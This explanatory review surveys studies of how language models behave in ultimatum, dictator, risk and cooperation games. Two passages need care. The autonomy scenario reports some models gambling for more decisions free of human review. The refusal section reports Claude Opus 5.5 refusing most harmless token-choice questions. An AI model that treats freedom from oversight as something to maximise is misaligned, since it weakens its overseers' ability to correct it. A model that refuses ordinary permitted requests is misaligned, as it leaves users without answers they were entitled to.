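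The name "Spock mode" also somewhat overstates how rational tiny offers are. They maximise profit only if the other player accepts them, and people often reject offers below 20 per cent. When GPT-5 mini advised a user playing against another person, it suggested offering about 3.5 per cent on average. Araujo and Uhlig assumed that a person accepts 25 per cent or more and rejects anything less. Under that assumption, GPT-5 mini's advice cost the user about 92 per cent of the money available, while DeepSeek's near-even splits cost its user about 31 per cent. The losses depend on the cut-off, but it would have to be very low for GPT-5 mini's advice to earn more than DeepSeek's.

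### Altruism or fear of rejection

Each model also had to explain its choice, and Araujo and Uhlig found that most of the generous offers came with an argument about risk. These explanations present rejection as the main danger and giving up money as the way to avoid it. Fairness usually appears as a way to get the offer accepted. In the revised abstract, they conclude that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

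If that is right, "altruistic" is the wrong word, since the model shares money only to get a deal and not out of concern for the other player. The motive matters in practice because telling a model what the other side is likely to accept should reduce an offer made out of fear of rejection, but not one made out of such concern.

However, fear of rejection is not a complete explanation. In one reply, Mistral advised a user to keep $1 and offer $9 to an AI. An even split would have paid the user $5 if the AI accepted it, so the $9 offer makes sense only if an even split had less than a one in five chance of acceptance. Mistral's own answers as a responder give no reason to expect such a low chance, since on average it would accept 47 per cent. Either its estimate of the risk was very poor, or it aimed to get a deal without considering how much the user would keep.

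The models' explanations are weak evidence of how they reached their offers, as Araujo and Uhlig warn. Some explanations describe the game as "zero-sum", which is wrong because a rejection leaves both players with nothing. Others include advice to play tit-for-tat, though the game has only one round. Many models also kept using the language of fairness when their offers moved away from an even split.

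The dictator game would be a better test because nobody can reject the split, but Araujo and Uhlig did not run it. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns the internal features linked to giving, includes both the dictator and ultimatum games. It also includes a dictator game in which every dollar given becomes four, which allows a comparison between giving when it is cheap and giving when it is not.

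The extreme offers may also be specific to the models Araujo and Uhlig chose. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment in June with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini. All five offered between 30 and 47 per cent on average, and neither extreme appeared. Gu suggests that training has moved models towards human norms. But the comparison doesn't follow any one model over time, since most of the earlier models were small open ones and these are consumer products. The five still gave up between 25 and 63 per cent of the payoff they could have had.

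Models from different developers also still differ. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

### High stakes, with a push towards the minimum

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, April 2026) compares the offers of ten other models in the two games. Five of them offered more when the other player could reject the split, which the researchers call strategic.

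The human data come from an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran in villages in Northeast India and published in 2011. Its 916 participants played for sums between 20 and 20,000 rupees, or roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues used the same sums plus 200,000 rupees, and told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees. They asked each model 150 times in each condition.

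| | Average ultimatum offer | Offers more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the highest stake |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| *People in the 2011 experiment* | *19%* | *Not tested* |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
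| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

The human figure of 19 per cent is less than half the usual average of about 40. Andersen and colleagues wanted to see how responders react to low offers, so they wrote instructions designed to produce them. The instructions say that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer should offer the minimum. The models' prompts included the same argument. This makes GPT-5.1's offer of 45 per cent striking, while DeepSeek-R1's offer of 4 per cent may partly be a result of following the prompt.

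Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models failed to distinguish a game with rejection from one without. The prompts could also explain the models' offers. Both recommend the minimum, but the ultimatum prompt gives a longer argument for it, which includes the claim that a responder who wants money will not reject. A model that accepted this argument had no reason to offer more to avoid rejection, and the longer argument may have pushed its offer below what it gave as a dictator.

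The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 was acting strategically is more direct, because it writes out its reasoning before answering. As a dictator it almost always gave nothing. As a proposer it most often offered a single rupee but sometimes much more, and its reasoning was about how little it could offer without being rejected. In one example, the reasoning included the finding that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30 to 40 per cent. Using published research to predict the responder is sensible, but it means that the result partly measures what the model has read.

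The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model that did so consistently. Nine of the ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, whereas having that money made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Every prompt told the models to answer as if they were human, so these results don't show how they behave without that instruction.

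### Estimates of inequality aversion in open models

Two groups have fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to open models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2025, Corazzini and colleagues estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542 for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller relative of Gemma 3. In people α is usually larger than β, but Gemma-7B seems more averse to being ahead of the other player than to being behind.

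Neither estimate is very reliable. The model divided pots of only 2 to 10 in whole units, and as a responder it accepted almost any positive offer. Accepting 1 out of 10 implies an α of at most 1/8, well below the published estimate. The researchers estimated β from the model's offers in the ultimatum game, so a high β could again reflect fear of rejection rather than guilt.

The low α does fit other evidence about responders. *When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Schwieren and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 open models with 4,166 people after assigning the models more or less selfish personalities. More selfish people punished low offers more, but the models accepted 75 to 92 per cent of offers whatever their assigned personality. The other side can offer a delegate that behaves this way very little and still expect a deal.

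*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem with β by using a dictator game. In this version, the second player can refuse the money, but the first player then keeps the whole pot, so a rejection can't hurt the first player. Most of the models still gave close to half. The main exceptions were Gemma 3, which gave nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually gave very little.

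This is evidence, though not decisive, against fear of rejection as a general explanation for models' generosity. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified giving 40 per cent by noting that offers of 40 to 50 per cent "are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game but irrelevant in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject an offer. The model seems to have recognised a famous experiment but answered as if it were the better-known version, the ultimatum game.

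Cook and colleagues then fitted the formula to nine models. They publish their estimates as logarithms. Converted back, their estimates of the dislike of being ahead run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight models, and 0.17 for Maverick. The human figures they use for comparison are between 0.4 and 0.5. They conclude that inequality aversion is stronger in most of these models than in people.

The direction of these estimates is plausible, but their size is doubtful. Anyone with a β above 1 would rather throw away a dollar than be ahead of the other player by it, and nobody tested whether the models would do that. The fitted formula also has three unknowns (α, β and the amount of random noise in the choices), but choices in a single dictator game reveal only two things, how quickly offers become rarer below one half and how quickly they do so above it. Larger coefficients with more noise therefore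 fit the same choices equally well. The data show that most of the models prefer an even split, which requires a β above one half, but they can't be used to determine how far above.

### The same choice as a currency trade

Cook and colleagues also tested whether the preference for even splits holds in a different setting. In the plain version, two players must divide a pot, and Player A chooses what proportion to offer Player B. In the disguised version, a trader holds euros and dollars worth $100,000 and can offer to sell them to an institutional buyer at a discount. The trader gets the discounted price if the buyer accepts, or sells at the market rate for the full $100,000 if the buyer declines.

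The payoffs are the same in both versions. A 30 per cent discount costs the trader $30,000 and gives the buyer $30,000, just like giving away 30 per cent of a pot. The first player earns most by offering zero.

In the currency versions, the answers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. Other models also gave more self-interested answers, to varying degrees. Offers generally fell as the setting became more anonymous and as it became less obvious that something was being divided. Judging by the models' written reasoning, one cause may be that the disguise kept them from recalling the research on dictator games.

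This isn't necessarily inconsistent. "Divide a pot" suggests money that neither player has a claim to yet, while the trader already owns the currency, and giving a discount for no reason is a bad trade. Cook and colleagues deliberately chose settings with more social distance, which makes people less generous too. They found the effective wordings through a lot of trial and error, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change in setting would have the same effect.

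Even so, the result matters for predicting how a model will behave at work. Businesses delegate decisions about discounts, fees, refunds and commissions far more often than they ask someone to divide a pot, and those decisions look much more like the currency trade. A model that splits $100 evenly in a dictator game might therefore bargain hard over an invoice.

### Fairness with someone else's money

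The first term in the Fehr–Schmidt formula is the player's own payoff, which a language model doesn't have. Some models answer very differently when a person's money is at stake. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B gave away about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself against an AI, but advised a user in the same position to offer about 20 per cent. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 4 Scout gave about 45 per cent as a player but advised giving about 1 per cent.

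Neither study tested a delegate, so it is unclear whether one would behave more like the generous player or the stingy adviser.

Niszczota and Antoniou asked people what such a delegate ought to do. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the UK rated every possible split of £10 in a dictator game, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Some read that a person had made the split, and others read that a model had made it on a person's behalf. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of.

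The even split received the highest rating in both groups. People judged eight of the eleven splits less appropriate when a model made them, including every split that left the recipient with less than half. The researchers interpret this as a demand that models not be stingy. But the rating for the even split fell about as much as the rating for a gift of £4, and more than the rating for a gift of £1, although ratings for the lowest gifts had less room to fall. People may partly object to letting a model decide at all. The differences were small, at most about a third of a step on the four-step scale.

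In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it is to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. They found rejecting a low offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a model had made the offer, but they found rejecting an offer above half more appropriate if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person whose money the model is giving away. People had no clear objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

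On this evidence, a delegate should treat an even split as normal when it alone decides, and should never give away more than half without instructions. The evidence is ratings from two rich Western countries, though, and people may act differently from how they judge. In *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024), people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

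A particular principal may also want something different from the norm for strangers. Someone with a β of 0.2 would give nothing in a dictator game, while a delegate with Gemma-7B's estimated β of 0.542 would give away half of that person's money. It seems reasonable that the principal, rather than the model, should decide how much to give, within the law and ordinary decency.

In the ultimatum game, a delegate also has to judge what the other side will accept, and even a principal who doesn't care about fairness may do best with a relatively generous offer. As an invented but plausible example, suppose responders accept 20 out of 100 half the time, accept 40 in 19 cases out of 20, and always accept 50. Offering 20 earns the principal 40 on average, offering 40 earns 57, and offering 50 earns 50. The even split therefore earns 7 less than the best of these offers, while the stingy offer earns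 17 less.

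## Taking risks: gambles, portfolios and realistic choices

A low offer in the ultimatum game is partly a gamble, so a model's offer depends on both how it expects the other player to respond and how much risk it accepts. Gambles with stated odds measure risk tolerance more cleanly.

### Raising the sure amount

In November, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) published results from such gambles in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. Models chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of 20 tokens and a 50 per cent chance of none. Tokens here are points in a made-up game, not the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The sure amount rose from 5 to 15 in steps of one, which made eleven questions. The researchers asked each model every question 50 times and recorded how often it took the sure amount.

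The gamble's expected value is 10 tokens, so a cautious model starts taking the sure amount somewhere below 10. To find the switch, the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the eleven rates:

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is the sure amount, and a and b determine where the curve sits and how steeply it rises. The curve crosses one half where a + bx = 0, so the certainty equivalent is −a/b.

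A risk-neutral model should score 10 on this ladder, but it usually scores about 9.5. It gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when that is 11. At 10 the two options are worth the same, and most recent models take the sure tokens. Their switch therefore falls between 9 and 10, and because no question tests the amounts in between, the curve puts it at the midpoint. A model that always gambled at 10 would score 10.5, and one that chose at random there would score 10. Any score between 9.5 and 10.5 is therefore consistent with risk neutrality. The researchers call GPT-4.1 mini risk-seeking because it averaged 10.02, but that is almost exactly the middle of this range.

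GPT-4.1 was clearly risk-averse. Its average certainty equivalent was 7.57, so it typically chose a gamble worth 10 over a sure 7, but took a sure 8 over the same gamble. Later OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral, with GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The trend was less steady among the small models. GPT-5.4 nano, at 7.06, was more cautious than GPT-4.1, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were later within half a token of a neutral reading.

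Most of the newer models also switch abruptly. GPT-5.6 almost always gambles at 9 and almost never at 10, whereas people switch gradually over a range of amounts. A model like this is easy to predict, but a tiny improvement in an offer can reverse its decision.

The trend towards risk neutrality doesn't hold for every developer. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from seven families on dollar gambles with no story attached and expected values from $4 to $200. The newer Claude Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models were close to neutral at every size. The sensitivity of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to the size and spread of a gamble barely changed. Meta's Llama and Zhipu AI's GLM became more cautious. On the published figures, GLM-5.2 valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $65, while GPT-5.6 valued it at about $190, the value that counts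 as neutral on the scale used.

Yet GLM-5.2 came out at exactly 9.50 when it played for 20 tokens of its own. The answer may change because the 20-token prompt, unlike the bare gamble, specifies whom the choice is for. The dollar sign isn't the cause, because the model was just as cautious with larger sums of tokens.

### Larger sums

The researchers tested the effect of stakes with gambles whose expected values ranged from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, so the largest paid either $5 million or $15 million. The risk premium below is the share of the expected value that a model gave up to avoid the gamble.

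| | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B | near 0% | near 0% |

At the top of the range, Claude Sonnet 5 would take a sure $7.6 million instead of a gamble worth $10 million on average. Poor arithmetic can't explain this, because the prompt includes the gamble's expected value.

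Mikaelson and colleagues treat the change as an inconsistency that makes models harder to predict. They imagine a fund manager who tests a model on a small sum and is then disappointed by how it handles the whole portfolio. Their practical warning is right, but a perfectly consistent person could behave the same way. Suppose someone has $1 million and values every doubling of their wealth equally. The large gamble would leave them with either $6 million or $16 million, which is as good to them as having √(6 × 16) = $9.8 million for certain. Since they already have $1 million, they would accept a sure $8.8 million instead of the gamble, 12 per cent less than its average payout of $10 million. The $10 gamble hardly affects their wealth, so they would want almost the full $10 to give it up.

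The diminishing value of money can therefore explain GPT-5.6's pattern fairly well, but not Claude Sonnet 5's 10 per cent premium at the lowest stake, since $5 more or less makes no real difference to anyone with ordinary savings. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up human caution about large sums from their training data, or that later training may have made them more careful when more is at stake. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

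The steady results for the two smaller models may depend on the prompt. In the bare gambles, Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious as the stakes grew, and it valued the even chance of $400 at about $123. The stakes prompt gave the expected value, which may have led the model to choose by that number.

### Whose tokens they are

In another version of the 20-token gamble, the model chose for itself, on behalf of a person, or on behalf of another AI. In the last two cases, the prompt asked it to estimate what the other party would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models:

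| | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, like GPT-5.6, made no clear distinction. The researchers count Llama 4 Maverick among the five models that do distinguish, but all three of its readings lie between 9.5 and 10.5, so it may have changed only how it settled the tie at 10. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 5 were more cautious for a person, by more than a full token.

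The model is cautious partly because it has to predict what an unknown person would choose. Most people in such experiments are risk-averse, so a lower number is a sensible prediction, but the model may still be too cautious or not cautious enough.

Older models seem to have underestimated people's willingness to take risks. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,307 people in earlier lottery surveys in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. One Sydney question offered a choice between a sure 8 and an even chance of 20 or 0.5. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini each respondent's city, age, gender, education and income, and told the model to answer as that person. Both models chose more cautiously than the real respondents, although o1-mini came closer. Both were less accurate when prompted in Chinese, even though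 that was closer to the everyday language of the respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong.

The samples were uneven, with 997 people from Hong Kong, 64 from Sydney, and a Dhaka group of mainly taxi drivers. The prompt also told the models to weigh expected income against potential risks, which may have encouraged caution. If newer models overestimate people's caution in the same way, a model that tries to follow a person's wishes when deciding for them will turn down gambles that the person would have taken.

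Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that the tokens would earn a person $10 each, give an AI extra computing power, or steer an AI's later answers towards helpful behaviour, with more tokens meaning stronger steering. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. Most of the shifts were smaller than one token. There is no way to know whether the models treated any of these consequences as real.

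Comparing a model's choices for its own plain tokens with its choices for a person's money comes closest to testing an actual delegate's job. Four models switched to the sure amount earlier for the person's money: Kimi K3 by 1.42 tokens, Claude Opus 5 by 1.20, GLM-5.2 by 1.12 and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 1.06. GPT-5.6 switched at the same point for both. For the first four, a test in which the model plays for itself would give a misleading idea of how it handles a client's savings.

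### A pension fund, a drought and a question of autonomy

The same researchers also wrote thirteen realistic scenarios, six about human affairs and seven about an AI's own situation. Each keeps the structure of the gamble, a choice between one certain result and two equally likely ones. In one, a regional government facing a drought must choose between two crops. The safe crop yields a known amount of grain, and the other is equally likely to yield 7 tonnes per hectare or 1.

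Most models were close to risk-neutral in most scenarios. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered nearly every scenario as they would a bare gamble with the same numbers. So they would plant the risky crop, which yields either 7 tonnes or 1, whenever the safe one yielded clearly less than the average of 4. An adviser might well object that a harvest of 1 tonne could leave the region hungry, while a harvest of 7 would only give it a surplus.

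The exception for all three was a pension fund for public school teachers. The choice was between an investment that returns either 12 or 2 per cent a year for ten years, with equal chances, and one that returns a fixed rate. The two possible rates average 7 per cent, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes chose a fixed 5.5 or even 5 per cent.

They gave up more than those figures suggest, because returns compound. Over ten years, $1 grows to $3.11 at 12 per cent and to $1.22 at 2 per cent. The average is $2.16, which is what a fixed return of 8 per cent would produce. At 5.5 per cent the dollar grows to $1.71, so choosing the safe fund reduces expected final wealth by about a fifth.

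That may still be a good choice for a pension fund. Claude Opus 5 argued in one reply that the fund owes fixed payments, so a shortfall does more harm than a surplus does good. But the same facts can support either choice. With the fixed return at 5 per cent, Opus 5 chose the safe fund in one reply and the risky fund in another. In the second, it pointed out that pension funds typically need more than 5 per cent, so the safe fund would only guarantee a shortfall.

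Opus 5 was the only leading model that often departed from risk neutrality. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the thirteen scenarios, although it was only slightly cautious with bare gambles. The effect was largest in a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review. The choice was between a framework that fixes the number and one that leads to either 80 or 10 decisions out of 100, an average of 45. Opus 5 accepted a fixed 14, and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 turned down a fixed 34 because the average of 45 was higher.

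This probably doesn't measure an attitude to risk. A certainty equivalent can only do that if the chooser wants more of whatever is on offer. If Opus 5 doesn't want more autonomy, it has no reason to gamble for it, however willing it is to take risks. The neutral answers also aren't necessarily better, because giving them means treating freedom from human oversight as something to maximise.

Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, to find out why. Miscalculation explained at most 5 per cent of these choices for any model outside the GLM family, and up to 11 per cent within it. The older models could usually calculate the expected value, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 let the scenario outweigh it more often than their successors do. The share of replies that followed the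 expected value without engaging with the scenario rose from 35 per cent for GPT-4o to 93 per cent for GPT-5.6.

Although a model's written explanation may not reflect how it chose, the choices and the explanations both suggest that the newer models are neutral because they apply one rule nearly everywhere. This makes them predictable, but it also means that users with good reasons for caution may need to state them.

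### When the model refuses

The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5 but left it out of the main analysis because it refused to answer so often. It refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, even when the tokens led to nothing, and 69 per cent of the time when asked to choose for a person. It refused 70 per cent of the requests in the scenarios about AI and 33 per cent in those about human affairs. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 requests.

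Opus 5.5's refusals are different from choosing the safe option, though Mikaelson and colleagues describe them as more extreme risk aversion. A risk-averse model would take the sure tokens, which Opus 5.5 could have done. The paper's more detailed results suggest that the wording triggered a safety filter. In the autonomy scenario, the refusal rate was 89 per cent when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 per cent when it described the sure option first, although the risk was identical. A refusal still matters to users because they get no decision, but it doesn't show how much risk the model would accept.

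### Portfolios and one-letter answers

In July 2026, Buchanan and Foster used a different method and got a less neutral result. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), they asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. The prompt gives each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how far returns typically stray from the average. It ends with "I choose Option" so that the model's next output is the letter A or B. The researchers wanted to capture a model's default choice before it reasons.

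They describe the choices with a standard formula. If a return of x per cent is worth x − βx² to an investor, then a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is worth, on average:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

The term in brackets is the average squared return. When β is zero, only the expected return counts, and a larger β means more risk aversion. This β is unrelated to the one for guilt in the fairness formula.

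For the seven open models, the researchers could read the internal scores that a model gives to the letters A and B. They measured how much the gap between the scores grows with each extra point of return and shrinks with each extra unit of squared return. β is the second number divided by the first. For the five closed models, they asked each question 20 times and estimated β from the choices. They also swapped the order of the two portfolios to cancel out any preference for the first option.

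Every estimate was above zero, ranging from about 0.003 for Alibaba's two Qwen3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. The estimate was 0.007 for GPT-4o, 0.005 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.004 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

For example, portfolio A returns 8 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 15, and portfolio B returns 12 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 30. The average squared return is 15² + 8² = 289 for A and 30² + 12² = 1,044 for B.

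| | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.003 | 8 − 0.87 = 7.13 | 12 − 3.13 = 8.87 | B |
| β = 0.011 | 8 − 3.18 = 4.82 | 12 − 11.48 = 0.52 | A |

A and B are equally good when β is 4/755, or about 0.0053. Four of the twelve models have a β clearly above that value and would choose A, while seven have a β clearly below it and would choose B. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rounded estimate is too close to that value to tell which it would choose. Two people with the same savings could therefore end up with very different portfolios if they put the same question to different models.

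The formula also gives a certainty equivalent for B, the sure return that an investor would find exactly as good as B. It is 9.1 per cent for an investor with a β of 0.003 and 0.5 per cent for one with a β of 0.011. A riskless return was never one of the options, so these figures go beyond the data, but they show that the top estimate of β implies an extreme dislike of risk.

Ministral's β, the highest estimate, is also the least secure. It fell to about 0.004 when Buchanan and Foster reworded the question. When they drew different pairs of portfolios at random, the estimates for the seven open models changed very little, but the formula explained only 48 to 71 per cent of the variation in the models' scores.

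### Why one test finds aversion and the other neutrality

All twelve models were averse to risk in the portfolio test, while most of the 2026 models were nearly neutral in the token test. Scale explains part of the conflict. If a model valued tokens by the same formula as percentage points of return, the gamble for 20 tokens would be worth 10 − 200β, and nine sure tokens would be worth 9 − 81β. The model would take the nine tokens only if β were above 1/119, or about 0.0084. Ten of the twelve estimates of β are lower, so those models would come out at 9.5 and look perfectly neutral.

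Portfolios with standard deviations of up to 55 points reveal risk aversion that the token ladder is too coarse to detect. This comparison treats a token like a percentage point, which is arbitrary. Scale also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1's reading of 7.57 would require a β of about 0.015 or more, higher than any of the portfolio estimates.

Requiring a one-letter answer might also matter, since it prevents a model from writing out a calculation. Older OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they could explain their thinking first. But four small models in the portfolio test remained risk-averse when Buchanan and Foster let them reason. The estimate fell from 0.009 to 0.005 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.011 to 0.006 for Ministral, and it rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B. Conversely, GPT-5.6 averaged 9.49 tokens across conditions that included answering without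 reasoning. Forced short answers therefore seem to be a minor cause.

The type of model probably matters more. The portfolio test used only models that answer without a separate reasoning stage, several of them from 2024. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which compared many models with human choosers, reports that models fall into two groups. Reasoning models tend to maximise the expected payoff however the choice is presented, while conversational models respond more to context.

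Financial questions also seem to make models more cautious. Qwen3-8B came out at 9.50 in the token gamble but was risk-averse with portfolios, with or without written reasoning. The pension fund was also the only scenario that moved GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro away from neutrality. Text about investing often advises weighing return against risk, and a question that mentions standard deviations or retirement savings may lead a model to apply that advice. Neither study gave GPT-5.6 the portfolio question, so it isn't clear how risk-averse it would be there. On this evidence, a model that is neutral about tokens can't be assumed to be neutral about someone's investments.

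In a third set of results, Affonso found risk-taking scores below 0.09 for 20 of 25 models, which looks like very strong risk aversion, and suggests that training discourages extreme outputs. The scores come from two versions of the game of chicken and two games about sending and interpreting messages, not from gambles with stated odds, so they don't contradict the near-neutral results.

### Long odds and real losses

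Nearly all the gambles from Mikaelson and colleagues have even odds, and the payoffs are gains. Many decisions people want help with instead involve a small chance of a large loss, as with insurance, or of a very large gain, as with a start-up. People treat small probabilities differently from middling ones, so a model trained on human writing might too. A model's certainty equivalent for a coin toss is therefore weak evidence of how it would advise someone on flood insurance.

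The payoffs are also hypothetical. People usually become more cautious when real money is involved, and the study cites evidence that models' stated preferences are only loosely related to what they do as agents.

The portfolio test has a related gap, because it gives no odds. A portfolio with an expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 could offer an even chance of gaining 23 per cent or losing 7. It could also offer a 49-in-50 chance of gaining about 10 per cent and a 1-in-50 chance of losing 97. Both have the same μ and σ, so the formula gives them the same value for every β, although most people saving for retirement would care a great deal which one they got.

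## Where the tendencies come from and how far they can be set

A model's habits in these games could come from the text it learned from, its post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), its reasoning before it answers, or the instructions in the prompt. To isolate one of these, an experiment has to change it and keep the others fixed. That is easy with the prompt and fairly easy with reasoning, but hard with training, which developers mostly control.

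### Training text and post-training

Training a large model twice on different texts to compare how it behaves would be very expensive, so explanations based on training text are mostly informed guesses. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, suggest that models cooperate readily because people do. They cite an experiment in which people who decided quickly cooperated more than those who took their time, though researchers still debate what that result means.

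In Li and Shirado's data, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, even though it answers without a reasoning stage, while GPT-4o cooperated in 95. They mention different training data and weaker alignment with prosocial values as possible reasons, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

The most direct test of post-training would give the same game to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to the assistant its developer made from it. The experiments here provide less direct evidence. Affonso reports that models cluster by developer. Post-training could explain this, but so could the different texts that developers choose for training.

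Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, tested three 2023 releases of GPT-3.5 that they describe as differing mainly in the amount of training on human feedback. When the prompt described an altruistic character, the two earlier releases cooperated less with partners who defected, while the November release cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time whatever the partner did. This suggests that feedback training can change how a model cooperates, although outsiders can't check what else OpenAI changed between releases.

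### Reasoning before answering

Li and Shirado tested reasoning in a single-round public goods game with four players. Each player contributes all of their money or none of it, and the experimenter doubles the pot.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it was told to work through the decision in five or six steps before choosing, cooperation fell by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps the rate was 33 per cent. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

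This is a good test because the model and the payoffs stay the same. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". At least part of the fall may therefore come from a goal GPT-4o added in its reasoning steps, rather than from working out the payoffs more carefully.

The researchers also compared three models that answer directly with three reasoning models from the same developers, again with 100 trials per game:

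| | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
| o1 | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The other three games tested whether a model would give up money to punish unfair or uncooperative behaviour. When the victim was a third player, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and o1 in 59. Gemini's rate also fell from 100 to 81. But DeepSeek-R1 punished more than DeepSeek-V3 in two of the three games, so the results on punishment are less consistent than those on cooperation.

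In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less and the whole group earned less. The setting was unfavourable to o1, which had cooperated more in earlier trials when it had more to give. The researchers deliberately kept the amounts small and told the players only that future interactions were uncertain.

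*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The copies also chose whether to join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The prompts set no goal. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average and three other conventional models contributed about 14 or 15, while the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed 9.2 and 5.4.

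These comparisons are between different models, which may differ in much besides reasoning. The exception is o3-mini, which the researchers ran at three reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Average contribution | High contributors (15 tokens or more) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% |

Here the average contribution rose with more reasoning, the opposite of what the paper's title implies. The high setting also produced more free riders, so more reasoning seems to have pushed the copies towards the extremes. Copies at that setting earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Punishment probably caused this, because each token spent on it destroyed three of the recipient's.

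### Newer evidence on reasoning

The 2026 results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) measured how close groups of models came to the best joint outcome in several games. Reasoning versions were on average no further from it than non-reasoning versions, and prompting models to think step by step had no effect. Model size mattered more, and larger models did worse. In the public goods game, only 2.4 per cent of results came near the best outcome, so there may have been little cooperation for reasoning to reduce.

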